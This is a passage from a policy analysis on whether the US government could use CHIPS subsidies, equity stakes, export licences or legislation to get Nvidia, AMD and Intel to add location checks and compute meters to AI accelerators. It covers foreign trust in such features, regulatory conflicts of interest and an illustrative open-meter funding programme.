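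By Nvidia's account, the government had a limited part in Huang's return. The company said its directors had met him several times and were satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead", and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident that his return posed no national security risk. IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* notes that the company did not name the officials or report what they had said.

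Trump told CNBC that he had persuaded Nvidia's directors, saying "I spoke to them" and "I convinced them." Asked about a Semafor report that he had phoned into the board's meeting, he said he was "basically" represented at the board. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports both remarks. Nvidia has not said that Trump persuaded its directors.

Trump himself gave another explanation. He said the board became easier to convince once the share price had fallen by "forty, fifty percent", which seems to be an exaggeration. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30 per cent on the news, and The Vanguard USA reports that this erased the losses from Huang's absence. A 30 per cent rise makes up for a fall of about 23 per cent. A loss of that size was still very large for shareholders, and it gave the directors a strong reason to change their minds whatever the president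 said.

The board needed an assurance that only the government could give, because directors who feared that their chief executive was a security risk could hardly rehire him without one. Trump also said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. However, the president was pushing the board towards a decision that would please Huang, most investors and many employees. A request for a meter in every accelerator would please none of them, so the episode is weak evidence of how the board would respond to one.

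The investigations may have had more effect on Nvidia's products than the president's calls. On 17 November the board set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance. Three House committee chairs had asked Huang to sit for an interview in December. Trump also called on Nvidia to keep investigating its own compliance with export controls, according to CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026). On 30 November, a week after Huang's return, Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds would have to run its location software. The scrutiny gave Nvidia an obvious reason to act before the interview, though it may have planned the requirement for months.

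An investigation can also end in a binding agreement. In 2018 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE settled an export case with Commerce by paying $1 billion, placing another $400 million in escrow and accepting, for ten years, a compliance team chosen by Commerce. If officials found that a chip designer had broken export rules, they could ask for location checks as part of a settlement, with money in escrow to enforce it. Officials have announced no such finding against Nvidia, and the government can't count on one.

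### What the companies say about built-in controls

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* China's internet regulator had summoned the company shortly before to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. A kill switch here is a function that lets someone other than the owner turn a chip off remotely. Reber said that Nvidia's chips have none and should have none, because criminals or hostile states could find and use whatever the government had built in. His main example was the Clipper chip.

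Reber also addressed the comparison to smartphones, which their owners can locate or wipe remotely. He considered those functions acceptable because they are software that the user controls. Nvidia therefore objects to a permanent control that the customer can't refuse. That objection doesn't apply to Fleet Intelligence, which the customer installs and which can read data from the chip but can't change how it runs.

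That distinction has become harder to maintain since November 2026, because a foreign neocloud that must install the software to do business with Nvidia has not chosen it the way a phone's owner chooses to turn on tracking. The software still can't shut a chip down, so Nvidia can keep rejecting kill switches without contradicting itself. But its argument against location checks in general is weaker now that it requires one itself. Nvidia still decides which customers must run the check and what happens to those who fail it.

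AMD has said much less in public than Nvidia about built-in controls and does not appear to have campaigned against them, though it belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which criticised the Chip Security Act. AMD's server processors already use attestation to let cloud customers confirm that their data is being processed in a protected environment, which AMD markets as a benefit to them. Customers would get no such benefit from chips that report their location to the government, and AMD would risk losing orders if it introduced this feature before Nvidia did.

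The Chip Security Act, if Congress passed it, would remove that risk by requiring location checks on both companies' exported chips. AMD could then add the feature without giving Nvidia an advantage, and neither company would need a subsidy to make up for orders lost to the other.

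## Would features obtained through subsidies or shares be trusted and used?

A location check or meter that the government persuaded a chip designer to add would be useful only if customers bought the chips and officials, some of them in other countries, believed its reports. Researchers who work on governance features have written about both conditions, but hardly ever in connection with grants or shares.

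### What researchers ask governments to do

Most of them want governments to pay for research now and require the features later. Ansari argues that nobody can enforce a law that depends on technology that doesn't exist yet, and that passing one damages the regulator's credibility. In the meantime, he wants governments to agree on standards for chip registries and hardware security, which need no new inventions.

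Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) give a longer list in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research. They proposed the design that puts a guarantee processor and the accelerator in one tamper-proof enclosure. They want funding for an open-source security block that any chip company could use, ways to prove how much computing a training run used, and seals and cameras that would show whether someone had opened an accelerator already in service.

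They would then have governments create demand, for example by requiring the features in export rules, in data-centre security standards such as FedRAMP (the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies), and in the chips the government buys for its own sensitive work. But no existing standard covers tamper protection suited to AI chips, so officials who wanted to require it would have nothing to cite. CNAS suggests that NIST start from FIPS 140-3, its standard for secure processors, which has four levels of protection, and fill the gaps.

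CNAS also proposes using export licences as a reward. For countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, Commerce could presume approval for chips with secure location verification and denial for those without it. The export bureau showed some interest in this approach in October 2023, when it asked the public for technical solutions that might justify exempting a chip from its controls. O'Gara and colleagues like the incentive but warn that governments might need extremely high confidence in a feature before relaxing any existing control.

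Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, considers adoption a bigger obstacle than engineering. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, he wants governments to fund voluntary trials on the next generation of chips and to audit them publicly. Whether he or Ansari has the better case depends mostly on the feature. Nvidia already has software that can locate a chip, so the remaining question is who must run it. For metering, Ansari has the better case, because nobody has manufactured either of the two leading new designs or tested them against a physical attack.

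No published proposal appears to make a CHIPS award or a government shareholding conditional on a governance feature. CNAS came closest in December 2024, when it recommended that Natcast, the non-profit then running the CHIPS research programme, hold a "grand challenge" to develop secure features. It also wanted the government's packaging research programme to work on tamper-proof enclosures. Both proposals would have funded development without obliging any company to put the results in its products. In August 2025 Commerce moved to take back Natcast's funding, which left the grand challenge without an organiser.

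In March 2023 a group of former FBI agents, intelligence analysts and military officials asked the White House to set security requirements for companies seeking CHIPS money, according to Semafor's *Ex-FBI officials lay out security demands for companies to get billions*. They wanted a certification process by 2026 for chips used in critical infrastructure and national security, to stop hackers and foreign adversaries from adding back doors. Commerce could have used the same method for governance features by making awards depend on a specific certificate.

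### The case for public money

Chip companies already develop attestation because customers will pay to protect their data and AI models. Petrie and colleagues expect this demand to produce many of the parts that a governance feature needs, but it probably won't produce all of them. Commercial security protects a chip's owner from attackers, while a meter for checking compliance has to resist tampering by the owner, and few owners will pay extra for that. A company that developed a good open meter would also be giving it to its competitors.

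O'Gara and colleagues mention one commercial reason Nvidia might want to know how people use its products. Some customers have bought large numbers of its cheaper gaming chips and connected them to train AI, which breaks the company's terms of service. That could justify a simple check on gaming chips, but it gives Nvidia much less reason to measure what its best customers do with its most expensive accelerators.

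Public money would help less with software location checks, which Nvidia developed without a subsidy. It would help more with metering and with tamper-proof location hardware, which the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Chip Security Act, expects to need significant further research.

The other argument for public money is that it could bring meters into use sooner. Suppose that Congress decided to require meters after a serious incident in January 2030. On the estimate Ansari cites, they would come into wide use between mid-2035 and early 2038. If engineers had used public money to finish a design before the incident, that would happen in early 2034. The subsidy would not shorten deployment, which would still take four years because it depends on how quickly data centres replace their chips. O'Gara and colleagues also conclude from these long lead times that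 research can't wait until the need is clear. They see its purpose now as giving governments tools that they may later decide not to use.

Some of this money might be wasted. Petrie and colleagues accept that their proposal may be excessive or come too late. They argue that the research would improve the security of AI models anyway, and that even a few prototype chips would let two countries test a model together without revealing its details. These benefits are a fair defence of a research programme costing a few hundred million dollars, but they would not justify paying chip designers billions to make up for lost sales.

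### Would foreign buyers trust the chips?

A government that owns part of a chipmaker may make foreign customers nervous about what is in the chips. When Intel announced the share deal, it warned investors that having the US government as a large shareholder could bring new restrictions abroad, including under foreign subsidy laws, and adverse reactions from customers and foreign governments. Sales outside the United States provided 76 per cent of its revenue in fiscal 2024, or about $40 billion out of $53 billion. Intel was warning of possible losses from a passive stake with no product conditions. A location check added at the government's request would give customers a much more specific reason to worry.

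China's treatment of Nvidia suggests that shares are not the main source of distrust. Fortune (2025) reported that China's internet regulator summoned the company on 31 July 2025 and demanded documents about "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 chip. The regulator's statement, which TRT World (2025) published in English, referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technologies were mature. Nvidia denied this. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) points out that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law.

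At that time the US government owned no shares in Nvidia, and Congress had not passed the bill that would require location checks. The proposal alone was enough to raise the suspicion, or at least to give the regulator grounds for voicing it. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so its officials had a reason to cast doubt on the H20 whatever they believed about it. The objection therefore applies to any feature Washington asks for, whatever means it uses to get it, though a government equity stake makes the problem somewhat worse.

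Supporters of location checks reply that buyers have little to fear from them. The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, says the software it proposes would be transparent, would remain under the owner's control and could not slow or disable a chip. That answers concerns about the first version, but buyers who worry about later versions may find the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law more convincing. It warns that American officials could go on to require kill switches, and cites proposals from CNAS and the research organisation RAND, including one for chips that need a licence their users must keep renewing. CNAS says it doesn't support a remote shutdown that officials could use at will, but a data centre in Malaysia that buys accelerators for five years would have to trust the next American administration as well as the current one.

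The simplest remedy is to leave out any function that can stop the chip. Gomes cites research suggesting that a remote off-switch could deter buyers even in allied countries. Ansari expects other states to reject any design that gives one country control, no matter how well it is engineered. A feature that only reports is a weaker means of enforcement, but more customers would probably accept it.

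If the United States and China signed a treaty limiting the size of training runs, Chinese officials would need to trust the readings from meters in American data centres. They might suspect that the US government had persuaded a company it partly owned to hand over a secret key, which the government could use to sign false readings. Selling the shares would not remove that suspicion, because a government can also put pressure on companies it does not own.

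Petrie and colleagues would address the suspicion by having each country share its design documents and source code with the other, whose experts would question every decision they could not explain. The experts would also dismantle finished parts to check them against the documents. Later, an international body would supervise the factories that made the important components. Ansari adds that, as in nuclear inspections, it may be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, even if the chip is not tamper-proof.

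### A regulator that earns money from sales

If location checks showed that a large customer was passing accelerators on to China, Commerce would have to decide whether to stop sales to that customer. It might hesitate if the government was making money from those sales.

Commerce's Intel shares add only a little to this conflict, because the government already taxes Intel's profits. If Intel earned an extra $100 million and paid the full federal rate of 21 per cent, the Treasury would collect $21 million. A 5.8 per cent holding would give the government a claim on about $4.6 million of the rest. The tariff on chips bound for China creates a stronger interest. It brings in $25 million on $100 million worth of H200s, whether or not Nvidia makes a profit, but only if the government allows the shipments. Nvidia's decision to stop those shipments in November 2026 has removed most of that incentive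 for now.

Officials could also misuse a feature to help a company the government partly owns. Ann Skeet, an ethics specialist at Santa Clara University, told S&P Global that the administration could make other companies' access to China depend on their using Intel's chips or factories. Similarly, if Intel developed a signing circuit with public money, Commerce could write an export rule that only this circuit satisfied, and Nvidia and AMD would have to license it from Intel. The rule might both serve a sound security purpose and favour Intel, and outsiders would struggle to tell which mattered more.

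Owning shares in Intel has not stopped the Commerce Department from regulating foundries. Its export bureau tightened the rules for them in November 2026, more than a year after the department became a shareholder. But Intel's foundry has few outside customers to lose, so this is weak evidence that Commerce would regulate against its own financial interest.

Congress could reduce the conflict by setting the penalties in advance. For example, a law could automatically suspend a customer's licence if more than 2 per cent of its accelerators failed to answer location pings for 30 days, and require an independent laboratory to publish the failure rates. An official who wanted to protect a profitable customer would then have to grant a public exemption instead of ignoring the failures.

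### What if only one company has the feature?

If AMD accepted public money to put a meter in its accelerators and Nvidia did not, customers who objected to metering would buy from Nvidia. Those who stayed with AMD would mostly have nothing to hide, so the government would have paid to meter the customers it was least worried about.

A law could close this gap by applying to every company at once. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) would have given the Commerce Secretary one year to require location verification on all covered chips before export. It limited the requirement to technology that was "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law took effect, so a subsidy to one company could have affected the others. A working feature in AMD's chips, for example, would have been good evidence that Nvidia could provide one too. But the amendment covered only location, so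 requiring a meter would take another law.

A law of this kind can also benefit the companies that comply. The Senate's version of the Chip Security Act states in its findings that security mechanisms could allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. Those benefits would go to every designer that complied, including those that never took a subsidy.

Gomes warns of the opposite problem, that a company gains power over its rivals if the law requires a feature only it can supply. He proposes standardising the queries an inspector can send to a chip and the format of its responses, while letting each company patent the circuits that produce those responses. Commerce could apply this to an award by paying AMD to develop a meter on condition that anyone may use the interface for free. Nvidia could then build its own version without AMD's permission.

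### An open meter, paid for on delivery

A programme designed around these objections might cost about $300 million, less than a tenth of the research money that Commerce has promised in exchange for shares. In this case it would take no shares. (The sums here are only illustrative.)

NIST would first publish what the meter had to do and how laboratories would test it. The meter would count the accelerator's operations and sign the total, but could not slow or stop the chip. Three teams would each design a meter, starting from an existing open security design, and publish everything. Each team would receive $10 million at the start and another $40 million if its test chip passed, so this stage would cost at most $150 million. A further $50 million would pay outside laboratories, some chosen by other governments, to attack the test chips, with bounties for any flaws they found. The laboratories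 would decide whether a chip had passed, so Commerce could not reward a favoured company whose chip had failed.

The remaining $100 million would go to companies that used the meter in their products. Any designer could claim $20 a year, for up to five years, for each of the first million accelerators sold with it. Each year a laboratory would test a sample of those accelerators in the field, and a designer that had disabled the meter with a firmware update would lose that year's payment. The payments would total up to $100 per accelerator, which might cover some of the engineering but would not make up for lost sales. The larger reward would have to come from easier export licences like those CNAS proposes.

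Foreign inspectors could read the design and choose accelerators at random from the factory or from customers. They would cut open the metering part and compare it with the published layout. If a fraction *p* of the accelerators had an altered meter, and the inspectors could recognise an alteration when they saw it, their chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

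If one accelerator in a hundred had been altered, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Inspecting the sample would destroy $9 million worth of hardware, at $30,000 per accelerator. If someone had put a back door into the whole production run, every accelerator in the sample would contain it.

The accelerator is harder to inspect, because it has tens of billions of transistors and Nvidia would not publish its layout. The meter would therefore be better as a separate processor, as Petrie and colleagues propose. A remote command to a hidden circuit in the accelerator would then have to go through a part that foreign inspectors had checked. The inspectors still could not rule out a circuit that acted without a command, for instance on a set date.

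Commerce would also need to work out what it could legally show Chinese inspectors. US export rules generally don't cover published technology, so the open meter should cause little difficulty. Access to a factory is more sensitive, particularly if its owner has a CHIPS grant and accepted the limits on joint research with Chinese organisations. The award would have to state that an inspection is not joint research and specify which parts of the factory the inspectors could enter.

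The programme would not force designers to take part. Nvidia could ignore payments of $100 per accelerator, and probably would if customers disliked the meter, unless an export rule or a law gave it a stronger reason to take part. Even if a regulator in Beijing inspected the meter and found nothing wrong, it could still tell Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

Accelerators already in service would have no meter. Gomes thinks governments can tolerate this for a while, and compares it to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out ozone-damaging chemicals over many years. Gradual replacement may work for ordinary users, who will eventually buy new accelerators, but a government that wants to evade a limit could keep its old ones. A country with its own advanced chip factories could also make new accelerators without meters, and Petrie and colleagues concede that their design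 could not prevent this.

Even a perfect meter would measure only the amount of computing. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system searching software for security flaws. The chip does the same work whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them, so officials would still need inspectors, informants and ordinary intelligence work to learn the user's intent.
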